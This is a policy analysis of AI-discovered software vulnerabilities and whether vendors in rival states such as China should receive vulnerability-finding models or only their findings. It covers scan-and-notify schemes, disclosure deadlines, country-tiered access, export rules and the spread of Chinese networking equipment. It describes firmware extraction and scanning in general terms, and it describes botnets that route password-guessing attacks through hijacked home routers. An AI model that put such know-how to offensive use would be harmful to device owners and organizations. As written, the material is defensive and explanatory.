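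A stronger objection is that sharing the tool could make both sides more dangerous. Emilio Iasiello, a cyber intelligence analyst writing for OODA Loop, argues that tools for finding flaws mostly help attackers. Defenders already have more warnings than they can handle and must test and schedule repairs without disrupting operations, while attackers need only one flaw they can still exploit. Zhou Hongyi's speech supports this objection, since it described vulnerability-finding AI as a strategic asset for both defense and offense.

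Iasiello's point is a strong argument against sharing the tool for the sake of stability, but a weaker one against sharing findings, which let the recipient fix flaws without giving it a tool to find more. Sharing findings might not make China feel much safer, though. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese experts see joint safety testing as a possible cover for spying. They could be equally suspicious of bug reports, because a vendor that receives them can't know whether American intelligence agencies have withheld others.

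### Who would share the tool, and who only the findings

The full position, that vendors in rival states should get the tool early, has few named supporters. The Chinese think tank representative in Singapore came closest by asking Anthropic for access, though not on behalf of a vendor. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, goes further in principle. In a September blog post, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu argued that everyone should have the most advanced AI, openly and cheaply. That would include router makers but also criminals, and Liu was concerned about a few companies concentrating power, not about repairing software.

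*We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (Stimson Center, Washington, 2026) warns that tight controls concentrate power and divert money from patching and stronger infrastructure, and that open models will soon catch up anyway. Yet it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and it doesn't discuss vendors in rival states. Its argument for eventual wide access is compatible with leaving Chinese vendors out at first.

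Other proposals stop short of sharing the tool. Eoyang wants customers to test Chinese products and manufacturers to fix the problems customers find, but does not propose giving those manufacturers Mythos. The American experts described by Geopolitechs would, without sharing core models, cooperate with China on testing, safety standards and ways to reduce risk. Castillo and Chan report that China's foreign ministry has called for all parties to work together on AI, but this call is too general to count as a request for the tool or the findings.

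Anthropic has moved some way toward sharing findings. Glasswing partners originally wanted confidentiality, partly because they feared attackers would target them, according to a Reuters report by Babu. Rules loosened in May let them share findings even with the press, subject to responsible disclosure norms. ITPro points out that this also keeps Anthropic from becoming a bottleneck as the number of flaws grows. A partner that finds a flaw in a Chinese competitor's router may now warn the manufacturer, but is not obliged to.

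## The case for scanning foreign code and notifying the vendor

Under the compromise, a trusted organization would scan foreign products and send each manufacturer only the findings, which would make such warnings routine. That organization could be the AI developer, a security firm, a government center or a large customer such as a phone company.

Scanning foreign code and notifying the vendor helps users only if outsiders can find the important flaws without the vendor's cooperation and the vendor then repairs them. The evidence that outsiders can find flaws is much stronger than the evidence that vendors repair them.

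### How a scan works

A security firm that wants to scan a Chinese router needs its firmware, the built-in software that runs the device. Many manufacturers post firmware files online so that owners can install updates. If the router's manufacturer doesn't, the firm can buy a router and copy the firmware from its memory chip. The firm then unpacks the file into its parts, such as the operating system, the login page and code the manufacturer took from other projects.

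Breaking Defense describes how two American firms automated the search before today's AI models existed. Their software looked for passwords and cryptographic keys left in the firmware, and for code that matched known flaws. Finding new flaws was hardest because it required working out how the program would behave when it ran and where it could go wrong. A human still had to tell the software what to look for. A model like Mythos can do much of that reasoning itself.

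Next, the firm has to confirm that each suspected flaw is real. Anthropic did this with a willing vendor when it worked on Mozilla's Firefox browser. Anthropic reports that one researcher reproduced the first flaw on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running the latest version of Firefox, and two colleagues then checked it. They sent Mozilla a description and a patch that Claude had written. By then, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk, without validating each one.

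Choosing whom to tell about a vulnerability is easy with a browser but can be hard with a cheap device. In 2026 Finite State, an American company that analyzes firmware, took apart a type of internet-connected camera that one manufacturer makes and other companies sell under their own names. It found a vulnerability from 2002 that everyone in the supply chain had missed. The company whose name is on such a camera may have no engineers who can fix the flaw, and the manufacturer may have copied the faulty code from a supplier. The report has to reach whoever can change the code, and then every company that sells devices containing it. If the recipient is Chinese, the report may also reach the Chinese government under the RMSV, and US sanctions law may limit what an American finder can send.

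The finder then sets a deadline and checks the vendor's fix. In 2017 ReFirm Labs, whose team included former NSA hackers, found a backdoor in a camera made by the Chinese company Dahua. According to Breaking Defense, Dahua ignored the firm at first and then said its latest update had fixed the problem. ReFirm unpacked the update and found the same backdoor in a different part of the code.

### Working without the source code

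Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler turns it into object code, the ones and zeros that a device runs. Companies guard their source code, and Breaking Defense reports that Chinese companies are especially reluctant to show theirs to Western security experts. A firm that scans a closed-source Chinese router therefore usually has only the object code.

Compiling removes most of the names and comments that explain what each part of a program is for. The scanner has to reconstruct the logic, so it will probably miss some flaws and raise more false alarms. It also can't write a patch for source code it has never seen. Anthropic includes a candidate patch only where it has access to the source, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Mozilla got a patch with its first report, but a router maker would have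 to write its own.

Current models are very good at finding vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on CyberGym, an academic test, language models went from finding under 20% of vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But CyberGym uses open-source projects, so it is weak evidence of how well models find vulnerabilities in router firmware.

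Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used products, offers better evidence. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, reports that language models have raised the number of flaws the team finds in some products from a few a year to several a week. Many of the flaws on the team's public list, *Reporting Transparency* (Project Zero, 2026), are in Apple's and Samsung's image software, whose source code those companies don't publish. Skilled outsiders with AI can evidently find plenty of serious flaws in closed products, though it is harder to know how many they miss.

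### Finite State's scan of Huawei

Outsiders could scan foreign firmware at scale even before these models existed. In 2019, Finite State published a study of business networking equipment made by the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. It covered 558 products and 9,936 versions of their firmware, which contained more than 1.5 million files. Breaking Defense reports that the scan took 36 hours.

According to Finite State's *Supply Chain Assessment*, 55% of the firmware versions had at least one potential backdoor, and the average version contained 102 known vulnerabilities. Huawei's engineers had also written unsafe functions with the names of safe ones, so unsafe code could look safe. One Huawei device carried the highest risk in six of nine categories when compared with similar devices from the American companies Juniper and Arista.

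Finite State's count of potential backdoors included default passwords, even those the owner could change. Most of the known vulnerabilities came from outdated third-party components, and a flaw in a component doesn't always give an attacker a way into the device. Finite State also sells this kind of analysis, which is another reason to treat its numbers with some care. The company drew no conclusion about whether Huawei had left the openings on purpose.

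The study is a better precedent for scanning than for notifying. Finite State published its overall results for policymakers during a debate about banning Huawei, and said it would verify hundreds of potential zero-days and disclose the real ones properly. Huawei disputed some of the findings (InfoQ, *Huawei Firmware Analysis Reveals Security Problems*, 2019). Four days after Huawei responded, Finite State (2019) replied that Huawei had underinvested in finding root causes and fixing problems systematically. A vendor that expects a report to be used to argue for banning its products has less reason to cooperate with the sender.

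### Britain's Huawei inspection center

Britain tried a much closer arrangement in November 2010, when the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, where inspectors could examine Huawei's source code. The center belonged to a Huawei subsidiary, but its staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, led the government's dealings with it. From 2014, an Oversight Board with members from the government, Huawei and British phone companies reviewed its work. In 2020 the center had 39 staff and produced 30 reports, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021).

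The inspectors had to establish that the source code they read was the code running in British networks, a property called binary equivalence. The board was still reporting progress on this in 2021. A firm that scans firmware largely avoids the problem because it examines what the manufacturer ships.

The center found many faults, but Huawei was slow to fix them. The board's 2019 report found "no material progress" on the previous year's issues, according to Telecoms Tech News (2019). It attributed the problems to poor basic engineering, and the South China Morning Post reported that British officials did not see Chinese state interference as the cause. According to Converge Digest, the 2020 report discussed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use and systemic problems in how Huawei had dealt with earlier flaws.

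According to the report published in 2021, Huawei had made sustained progress on specific issues from previous reports, for example by replacing circuit boards that contained an outdated component. But the center kept finding new issues, and the board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's engineering during 2020.

By then, Britain had told phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government made that decision in July 2020, after new US export restrictions cut Huawei off from important chip suppliers.

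Supporters of scan-and-notify can take some comfort from this history, because the compromise needs only individual repairs to succeed. A patch protects users even if the manufacturer's engineers keep making mistakes. But scanning would have to continue as long as the products were in use. The British center also had source code, a decade to work and the backing of Huawei's large customers. An unexpected email from an American AI company would put much less pressure on a router maker.

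### What AI companies find and report

Anthropic scans open-source software and reports flaws to the people who maintain it. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Suspected flaws that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
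| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reported findings include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without an outside check, and some of these may be false alarms. Anthropic knows of patches for about 12% of the reported findings. That share should grow, since patches take time. But these maintainers can read their own source code and often get a proposed patch, so a foreign vendor without either would probably be slower.

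There is little public evidence that anyone has reported AI-found flaws to Chinese or Russian vendors. None of the projects Anthropic has named belongs to a company from either country, although it withholds most names until the disclosure deadline passes. Its policy covers closed software only where it has permission to test, so a closed Chinese router would have to be scanned by someone else, such as a phone company that uses it.

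Project Zero tests closed products, but none of the companies on its 2026 list is based in China or Russia. The nearest case is Imagination, a British graphics chip designer that a fund backed by the Chinese state bought in 2017. Project Zero's four reports to Imagination took 84 to 101 days to resolve, about as long as the slowest reports to Samsung. The list doesn't show which flaws the team found with AI.

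### When reports overwhelm the vendor

A large manufacturer can assign engineers to a hundred bug reports, but a small one might have two people who understand the code. Anthropic's policy is to agree on a manageable pace before sending many findings to one project. Its faster channel, OSS Scanner, sends open-source maintainers reports straight from the model. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, because many others are overwhelmed.

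In June the Linux Foundation tried to add staff by launching Akrites, a shared security response team for critical open-source projects, with about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Nothing similar exists for the makers of cheap closed-source routers.

A scanner could send a small vendor only its most serious flaws. Models are fairly good at ranking flaws by severity, and Claude's ratings exactly matched those of the outside firms in 88% of 1,868 cases. A Chinese vendor could also use a Chinese model to write the fixes, since fixing a known flaw is usually easier than finding an unknown one. But a scanner that sends ten flaws and keeps ninety for later is holding ninety unpatched flaws in a foreign product, and the vendor has reason to worry about who else can see them.

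### Deadlines for a vendor that does not answer

In November 2026 Google and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for publishing flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that when one model can find a flaw, another increasingly can too, so flaws no longer stay private for months.

| | Anthropic, for reports from January 1, 2027 | Google Project Zero |
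| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal deadline | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |
| If the vendor patches early | Usually waits 30 days after the patch to publish full details | Publishes at the original deadline |
| If the vendor needs longer | 14 more days if it is making progress, and possibly more for complex repairs | Rare exceptions |
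| If the vendor doesn't reply | Contacts an outside coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline | Publishes at the deadline |

The companies disagree about whether to wait after a patch before publishing the flaw. Anthropic waits so that users have time to install the patch. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so waiting only creates a false sense of secrecy. Google's rule gives vendors a good reason to patch quickly, because users have 80 days to install a patch released on day 10 before Google publishes, but only one day if the patch comes out on day 89.

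Neither rule works well for a router maker that never replies. If the finder publishes the flaw, anyone can learn how to break into the routers, and the owners have no patch to install. If the finder stays silent, attackers with similar models may find the flaw anyway, and the owners won't know to protect themselves. Publication makes more sense when owners can act on it. A phone company can block malicious traffic or replace the router, but most households will never read the notice.

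Much of a disclosure deadline's value comes from the threat of publication, which pushes vendors to fix flaws before the deadline expires. Publishing a flaw that a vendor will never patch mostly hurts the vendor's users, but making an exception shows other vendors that they can ignore reports too.

Anthropic has already made exceptions to its 90-day deadline for publishing flaws. In June the security company VulnCheck pointed out that ten findings had passed the deadline without publication, and that 168 more would reach it within 30 days. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it still hadn't published some overdue high- and critical-severity flaws, and gave their maintainers 30 more days. This leniency may well have protected users, but it makes future deadlines less credible.

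Vendors outside rival states also miss deadlines. Five of the six overdue flaws on Project Zero's November list were in Google's own Android and Pixel products. A finder that publishes a Chinese company's flaw on day 30 but gives an American company extra time would confirm Chinese suspicions about the whole arrangement.

A finder can also put pressure on a vendor without publishing the flaw. Since July 2025, Project Zero has named the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, while keeping the technical details private (Willis, 2025). A phone company that sees its router named can ask the manufacturer when the patch is coming. The finder could also privately tell large customers how to protect themselves, for example by turning off the affected feature. Neither step would do much to protect routers sold in shops.

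### Who else learns about the flaw

Whoever runs the scan learns about each flaw before the vendor does, so a Chinese manufacturer may fear that American intelligence agencies will keep the useful ones secret. The NSA has done this even with American software. It used a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a Windows flaw for about five years before Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2017.

The US government is also becoming more involved in handling AI-found flaws for defensive reasons. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* notes that Glasswing partners may share their findings with government agencies. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, recommends that the executive branch act as a clearinghouse that decides which vulnerabilities to fix first. That would help American defenders, but it could give the government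 a list of flaws that vendors haven't yet patched.

Even a finder with good intentions builds up a list of unreported flaws. Outside firms have confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings, but maintainers have received reports on only 1,862 of those. Some of the rest are duplicates or were already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report.

The hashes that Anthropic publishes are a partial safeguard. Each one covers a record that includes the date of discovery, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. Once Anthropic releases the record, a vendor can see how long Anthropic knew about the flaw before reporting it. The vendor can't see who else read the record in the meantime, or whether Anthropic had findings for which it never published a hash.

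The 2025 framework for differential access includes a related proposal called testing as a service. The owner of a very capable model, possibly a government, would test important organizations' systems and tell them what it found. As with scanning foreign code, the organizations would receive the findings but not the model. However, they would be trusted clients that had agreed to the tests. They could open their systems to the testers, who would probably find more that way than from a router's firmware alone.

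The framework anticipates that even these clients might fear a government tester would use their flaws in attacks. It also warns that an AI developer has little reason to provide such a service unless someone else covers the cost. Both problems are worse when the code belongs to a Chinese router maker that didn't ask for the scan.

Large customers outside the United States could ease these problems. A phone company in Germany or India that runs Chinese equipment has its own reason to pay for a scan, because it wants the flaws fixed, although its government may have hackers too. It can also refuse to buy more equipment until the manufacturer releases a working patch.

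## The case for grading access by country

A phone company in Germany or India can scan its Chinese routers with the best models only if an AI developer gives it access. If developers graded access by country, the German company would get the models on easy terms, the Indian company would get them with extra limits, and the Chinese manufacturer would get at most reports on its own routers.

The main advantage of grading access by country is that it could handle a large number of applicants. In June Anthropic predicted that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Nobody can investigate that many applicants in depth, and a published list of countries would settle part of each case in advance. The list would also give governments a reason to tighten their safeguards if doing so moved their companies into a better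 tier.

The current tiers in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) depend on a security team's work, not its country. The company's terms of sale do sort countries, but into only two groups.

### The AI diffusion rule

The best-known American attempt at country tiers was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, issued in the last days of the Biden administration. This "diffusion rule" dealt mainly with AI chips but also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the developer.

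The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) describes three groups of countries:

| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close allies | The US and 18 others, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and the UK | Almost unrestricted | Generally unrestricted |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Singapore, Israel and some NATO and EU members | Capped | Only under specified security measures |
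| Barred group | More than 20 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Licenses normally denied | Barred |

A firm in London would have counted as Chinese if its ultimate parent was headquartered in Beijing, because a company's address alone didn't determine its group.

For each country in the middle group, the bureau would normally approve chip licenses up to a fixed total of computing power for 2025 to 2027 and deny them beyond it. The bureau set separate caps for approved data center operators to keep their clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind those needed to train the most advanced models. A security program could similarly give the middle group the previous model.

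The control on model weights applied only to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. It would be less useful for a program like Glasswing, whose members send requests to a model without having its weights.

The Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before its main requirements were due to apply. The administration said the rule had "stifled American innovation," according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The bureau may not have deleted the text, since Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 740*, an online copy of the regulations, still lists three of the rule's license exceptions.

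As of late 2026, no comparable set of tiers for AI models has replaced it. Developers apply their own rules, and the US government intervenes case by case. The June 2026 export order, for instance, was a letter to Anthropic that covered foreign nationals of every country, including allies.

### License Exception ACE

An older American rule is closer to the subject, because it covers tools for hacking and surveillance. US exporters need a license to send certain "cybersecurity items" abroad. According to Arnold & Porter (2022), the Commerce Department controls them because buyers could use them to spy or to disrupt networks. License Exception ACE, short for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, lets exporters skip the license in many cases. The text in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* distinguishes both countries and types of user:

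| Recipient | What an exporter may send under ACE |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone in an embargoed state such as Iran or North Korea | Nothing |
| A government body in China, Russia or another country of concern | Nothing, apart from narrow exceptions for a few friendly governments |
| A private company in China or Russia | Items for disclosing a flaw or responding to an attack, and some items for banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of US companies |
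| A private company in most other countries | Most items |

The exception never applies if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the item to break into a system without its owner's permission.

Under these rules, an American finder could send controlled software to a private Chinese router maker when reporting a flaw, but could not use the exception to send it to a Chinese government agency. This is a useful precedent because the purpose of a transfer can matter as much as the country. A separate note removes some controls on technical information shared to disclose a flaw, so many bug reports may not need the exception.

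ACE also shows that a country list made for one purpose may not suit another. The diffusion rule treated Taiwan as a close ally, but ACE restricts exports to its government bodies. Barker, Rhee and Schmitt (2022) report that the final version narrowed the exceptions for some of those bodies. The diffusion rule put Vietnam in its middle group, but Mayer Brown (2022) includes it among the countries where ACE restricts private users too. A developer that wanted tiers for AI security tools would have to write its own list.

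### How allies got access in 2026

In practice, access already follows something like tiers. The Financial Times named 14 countries in Anthropic's June expansion, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Twelve had been close allies under the diffusion rule, and the other two, India and Switzerland, had been in the middle group. None had been in the barred group, though the list is incomplete, since Anthropic spoke of more than 15 countries.

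Japan's access came through its finance ministry. In May the three largest Japanese banks met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Japanese government also asked Washington to give them access, according to *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. On June 2 the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, confirmed that the government and some financial institutions had access, as Japan had agreed with the US Treasury. The Financial Services Agency's transcript, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), also records her explanation that outside specialists would do much of the practical work because banks don't write all their own code. Giving a Japanese bank access can therefore mean giving its contractors access, and the bank's country tier doesn't identify them.

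South Korea's science ministry confirmed the next day that the Korea Internet & Security Agency had access to Mythos, according to Stockopedia's *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom also joined, but the US order cut them all off about ten days later. Shin (2026) reports in *US export controls on Mythos put South Korea's Project Glasswing membership* that they had received credentials but had not begun actively using the model.

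Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, around the end of May, but the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that the agency had no active access at that point. After the June order, The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) listed ENISA among the organizations that had been cut off. ENISA more likely lost access that Anthropic had promised but not yet delivered. The same article reported that Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance."

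In September a European Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that the agency still had no access to the newer version 5.1. So the EU was one version behind, much as a middle tier of countries would be under graded access.

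Published tiers might have spared Brussels some of this, because ENISA could have prepared the required safeguards before asking for access. They would not have protected South Korea, even though it would be in the top tier of almost any American list. A list is much less valuable to allies if the government that wrote it can override it at any time. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that these tools help defenders greatly only if access is reliable.

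### Five applicants

Suppose a developer adopts three tiers. Applicants in the top tier may use the tool after an identity check and a security review. Those in the middle tier may use it only on their own code and networks, have a usage cap, and get each new model later. Those in the bottom tier may not use the tool, but they receive reports of flaws in their own products.

The developer still has to decide which fact about an applicant determines its tier. Location, ownership and nationality can all give different answers:

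| Applicant | By location | By ownership | By nationality of the people using the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korean chip maker with a factory in China | Top in Korea, bottom at the factory | Top | Mostly top |
| Indian telecom operator | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| Singapore firm with Chinese owners | Middle | Bottom | Depends on its staff |
| Chinese router maker | Bottom | Bottom | Mostly bottom |
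| Russian open-source maintainer on a US work visa | Top | No owner | Bottom |

A Korean chip maker with a factory in China should get the tool for its staff in Korea. Chinese authorities could put pressure on employees at the factory, so a sensible condition would keep both logins and details of unpatched flaws out of China. Engineers at the factory might then wait longer to fix their own machines.

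The Indian operator is in the middle tier on every test, but it may have to share its findings with a company in the bottom tier. If it scans the Chinese routers in its network, only their manufacturer can fix the flaws it finds. A rule against passing findings to a lower tier would defeat the purpose of the scan, so the scheme needs an exception for telling a vendor about its own product, similar to ACE's exemption for vulnerability disclosure. If the Indian state owned part of the operator, the developer would also have to decide whether to treat it as a government body. ACE uses a 25% ownership threshold for utilities in countries where that distinction matters.

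For the Singapore firm, the result depends on the exact wording of the ownership test. If one company in Shanghai owns it, the firm would count as Chinese under both the diffusion rule's parent test and Anthropic's 50% rule. If three unrelated Chinese companies own 30% each, no single parent controls the firm, so it might pass a test that looks only at the ultimate parent. It would still fail Anthropic's test because the combined share is 90%. ACE depends mainly on where a private user is located, so the firm would count as Singaporean under it in both cases.

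The Chinese router maker is easy to classify because all three tests give the same result. It would get only reports about its own routers, which amounts to the scan-and-notify compromise. A stricter scheme modeled on the diffusion rule would give it nothing.

The Russian maintainer is the hardest to classify. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, or a "deemed export". According to the Harvard Law Review, that means the country of the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so a Russian who later became a permanent resident of Germany would count as German. ACE allows most deemed exports to private Russians anyway, but the June order would have barred the maintainer along with nearly every other foreigner on a work visa.

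None of these tests measures the danger directly. In the maintainer's case, the danger is that Russian officials could demand details of unpatched flaws, perhaps by threatening relatives in Russia. A passport or an American address is weak evidence of whether they could.

### Objections to country tiers

The diffusion rule could use caps because inspectors can count chips and no one can send them electronically. But a company in Singapore could forward a bug report to Shenzhen in seconds. The bureau had the same problem with model weights, which anyone with a copy can send anywhere in the world immediately, so it required secure storage for them.

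Supporters of tiers can reply that access to a hosted tool can be controlled, as access to chips can. The provider can count users and tokens, and can cut off both. This is a good argument for tiered access to the tool, but not to its findings, because the provider can control only who hears about those first and how long before the patch.

Tiers can also offend partners. The diffusion rule's 18 close allies included only ten of the EU's 27 members, and Greece, where the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA is based, was not one of them. An EU agency that sent the same warning to every member would therefore be sending it to countries in different tiers. Governments that resent a low rank might turn to other suppliers. After the June order, the consultant Paul Triolo said in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) that companies and governments would explore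 models from outside the US, including capable Chinese ones that anyone can download.

The June order had no tiers, and it offended allies by treating them like everyone else. Shin reports that Ha Jung-woo, a former South Korean presidential adviser on AI, responded that countries need their own capabilities for when things go wrong. South Korea and Britain would probably have preferred a tier with stable conditions. Greece and Singapore might prefer private talks, which would avoid publicly ranking them below countries such as Belgium.

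Attackers could also route their requests through countries in the middle tier. According to Gibson Dunn, the bureau found that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips, which is why the diffusion rule covered parent companies. An ownership test works when a subsidiary declares its parent, but it does little against a front company that lies. Anthropic alleges that labs used thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. The concern would remain even for companies based in top-tier countries, as the American suspicions about SK Telecom showed.

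The best defense against front companies is to monitor what each user does. If a firm in Singapore says it makes payment software but starts searching power-grid controllers for flaws, it should lose access regardless of who owns it. Country tiers can direct this monitoring toward riskier places, but an AI developer that monitors well needs them less.

A vendor's country is also a poor guide to its importance. Grading by country could give the tool to a Belgian company with a thousand customers and deny it to a Chinese manufacturer with ten million routers abroad. Supporters can answer that a vendor's country should determine only what form of help it gets, and its importance should determine how soon. The Chinese manufacturer would then receive reports on its routers before the Belgian company received the tool.

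That answer works only if the tiers reflect whether a company could keep an unpatched flaw from its own government. The diffusion rule's middle group consisted of countries whose governments, in the bureau's view, had not adopted strong enough export controls on chips and computing power. Those controls have almost no bearing on whether a company could keep a flaw secret. A better list for security tools would start with each country's laws on such secrecy, including whether vendors must report flaws to the state, as China requires. Some friendly countries might rank lower on it than they expect.

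## How much of the world depends on equipment from rival states

The Chinese manufacturer with ten million routers abroad was an invented example. For real companies, sales figures are fairly good, counts of devices in use are rough, and measurements of how many owners install patches are rare. Nearly all of the hardware is Chinese, because Russia exports very little networking equipment.

### Who sells the equipment

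The research firm Counterpoint estimates that TP-Link and Xiaomi, two brands that began in China, made nearly 33% of the home Wi-Fi equipment shipped for retail sale worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 (republished in 小泵, 2026, *Global Retail Wi-Fi CPE Shipments Fall 6% YoY in Q1 2026*). The estimate excludes routers supplied by internet providers, which are sufficient for most households. Retail shipments in 2025 were about 34% below their 2021 peak, so many shop-bought routers now in use are probably around five years old.

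It is debatable whether TP-Link is a foreign vendor. The business that sells outside China has its headquarters in California and says it is separate from the Chinese company of the same name. Fortune (2024) reported that its American market share had almost doubled from 33% in 2021, which would put it around 60%. That figure is two years old, but Grips Intelligence's *TP-Link* (2026) shows the brand's revenue at Amazon and Best Buy growing by 15.5% between January and October. This revenue includes products other than routers.

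The figures below for other equipment come from IDC (2026), from GII Research, which sells market reports, and from two telecom consultancies, Dell'Oro and Strand Consult.

| Equipment | Makers | Share | Place and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home Wi-Fi sold at retail | TP-Link and Xiaomi | Nearly 33% of shipments | World, early 2026 |
| Home routers | TP-Link, Huawei, Xiaomi and Tenda | Over 70% | China, recent |
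| Business Wi-Fi | Huawei | 6.0% of revenue | World, early 2026 |
| Telecom network equipment | Huawei | About 30% of revenue | World, 2023 |
| Telecom network equipment | ZTE | About 11% of revenue | World, 2023 |
| 5G radio equipment | Chinese makers | 59% | Germany, 2022 |

Chinese equipment is often cheap, so its share of revenue probably understates its share of devices. Huawei's business Wi-Fi revenue grew 27.7% in a year, and IDC attributes the growth mainly to markets outside the United States, Canada and Western Europe.

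The best evidence for security cameras is a count of devices on the internet, though such counts have serious gaps. In 2021, the research site Top10VPN found that several million networks outside China had cameras from Hikvision or Dahua, the two big Chinese makers.

### How internet scans count devices

A scanner sends a short connection request to each of the roughly four billion addresses in the older internet numbering system. Some devices reply with a login page, a security certificate or a greeting that identifies the maker. The scanner compares each reply with a library of known ones and counts the matches. Some replies also include a software version, which lets researchers estimate whether the device has a particular flaw.

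Internet scans miss most home devices. A household usually has one public address, which belongs to its router, and the router discards unsolicited traffic from outside. A scan therefore can't detect a camera behind the router unless someone has opened a path to it. Many routers don't respond to scans either. A low count doesn't mean low risk, because an attacker who gets malicious software onto a laptop in the house can still reach all of these devices.

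Rebranding hides more of this equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment in the US, worries that banned companies could keep selling under new brand names or through unrelated sellers. In *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), the FCC asks whether manufacturers should have to disclose every brand name their devices carry. Without such a list, a scan for Hikvision cameras finds only those that still identify themselves as Hikvision.

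Scans can also count too many devices. Internet providers change customers' addresses, so a long scan may count one router twice, and some apparent cameras are decoys that security researchers have set up. The hidden devices probably far outnumber the duplicates, but nobody knows by how much.

### Attacks through hijacked devices

In September 2024, the FBI and agencies from allied countries published details of Raptor Train, a botnet, or group of hijacked devices that an attacker controls together. In June 2024, it contained more than 260,000 devices, including about 126,000 in the United States, 21,000 in Vietnam and 19,000 in Germany. The Beijing company Integrity Technology Group ran the botnet, and a Chinese state hacking group known as Flax Typhoon used it against organizations in the US, Taiwan and elsewhere.

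Raptor Train's devices included TP-Link routers and Hikvision cameras, as well as routers from Asus of Taiwan and cameras from Axis of Sweden and Mobotix of Germany. The agencies believed that manufacturers still supported many of the hijacked devices, so patches were at least possible. Restarting a device cleared the malware from its memory, but the attackers could break in again until someone fixed the flaw.

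TP-Link routers made up most of a smaller network that Microsoft calls CovertNetwork-1658, according to a Microsoft report quoted by Fortune. Hackers used the network to try a few common passwords on many accounts at an organization, sending each attempt through a different household's router. The attempts appeared to come from scattered home addresses, often only one per account per day, which is too few to lock an account or set off an alarm. A Chinese group, Storm-0940, used passwords guessed this way to get into think tanks, law firms, and government and non-government organizations. Microsoft estimated that about 8,000 devices were active at any time. It said the operators had exploited a flaw in the routers but hadn't identified which one, so it is unclear whether a patch existed.

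The third case involved American brands. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that had broken into American infrastructure, hid its traffic behind the KV botnet. Around the end of 2023, the FBI removed the botnet's malware from hundreds of routers in the US. Most were end-of-life Cisco and Netgear models, which their makers no longer patched.

| Botnet | Devices | Main makers | Could the maker have patched them? |
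| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raptor Train | Over 260,000 in June 2024 | Mixed, including Chinese, Taiwanese and European | Often yes |
| CovertNetwork-1658 | About 8,000 at a time | Mostly TP-Link | Unclear |
| KV | Hundreds in the US | Mostly Cisco and Netgear | No, support had ended |

These cases show that Chinese hackers are willing to use any company's products. They are not evidence that Chinese routers are easier to hack than others, because none of the counts adjusts for market share. A brand with a large share of the market should have a large share of the hijacked devices even if its security is average.

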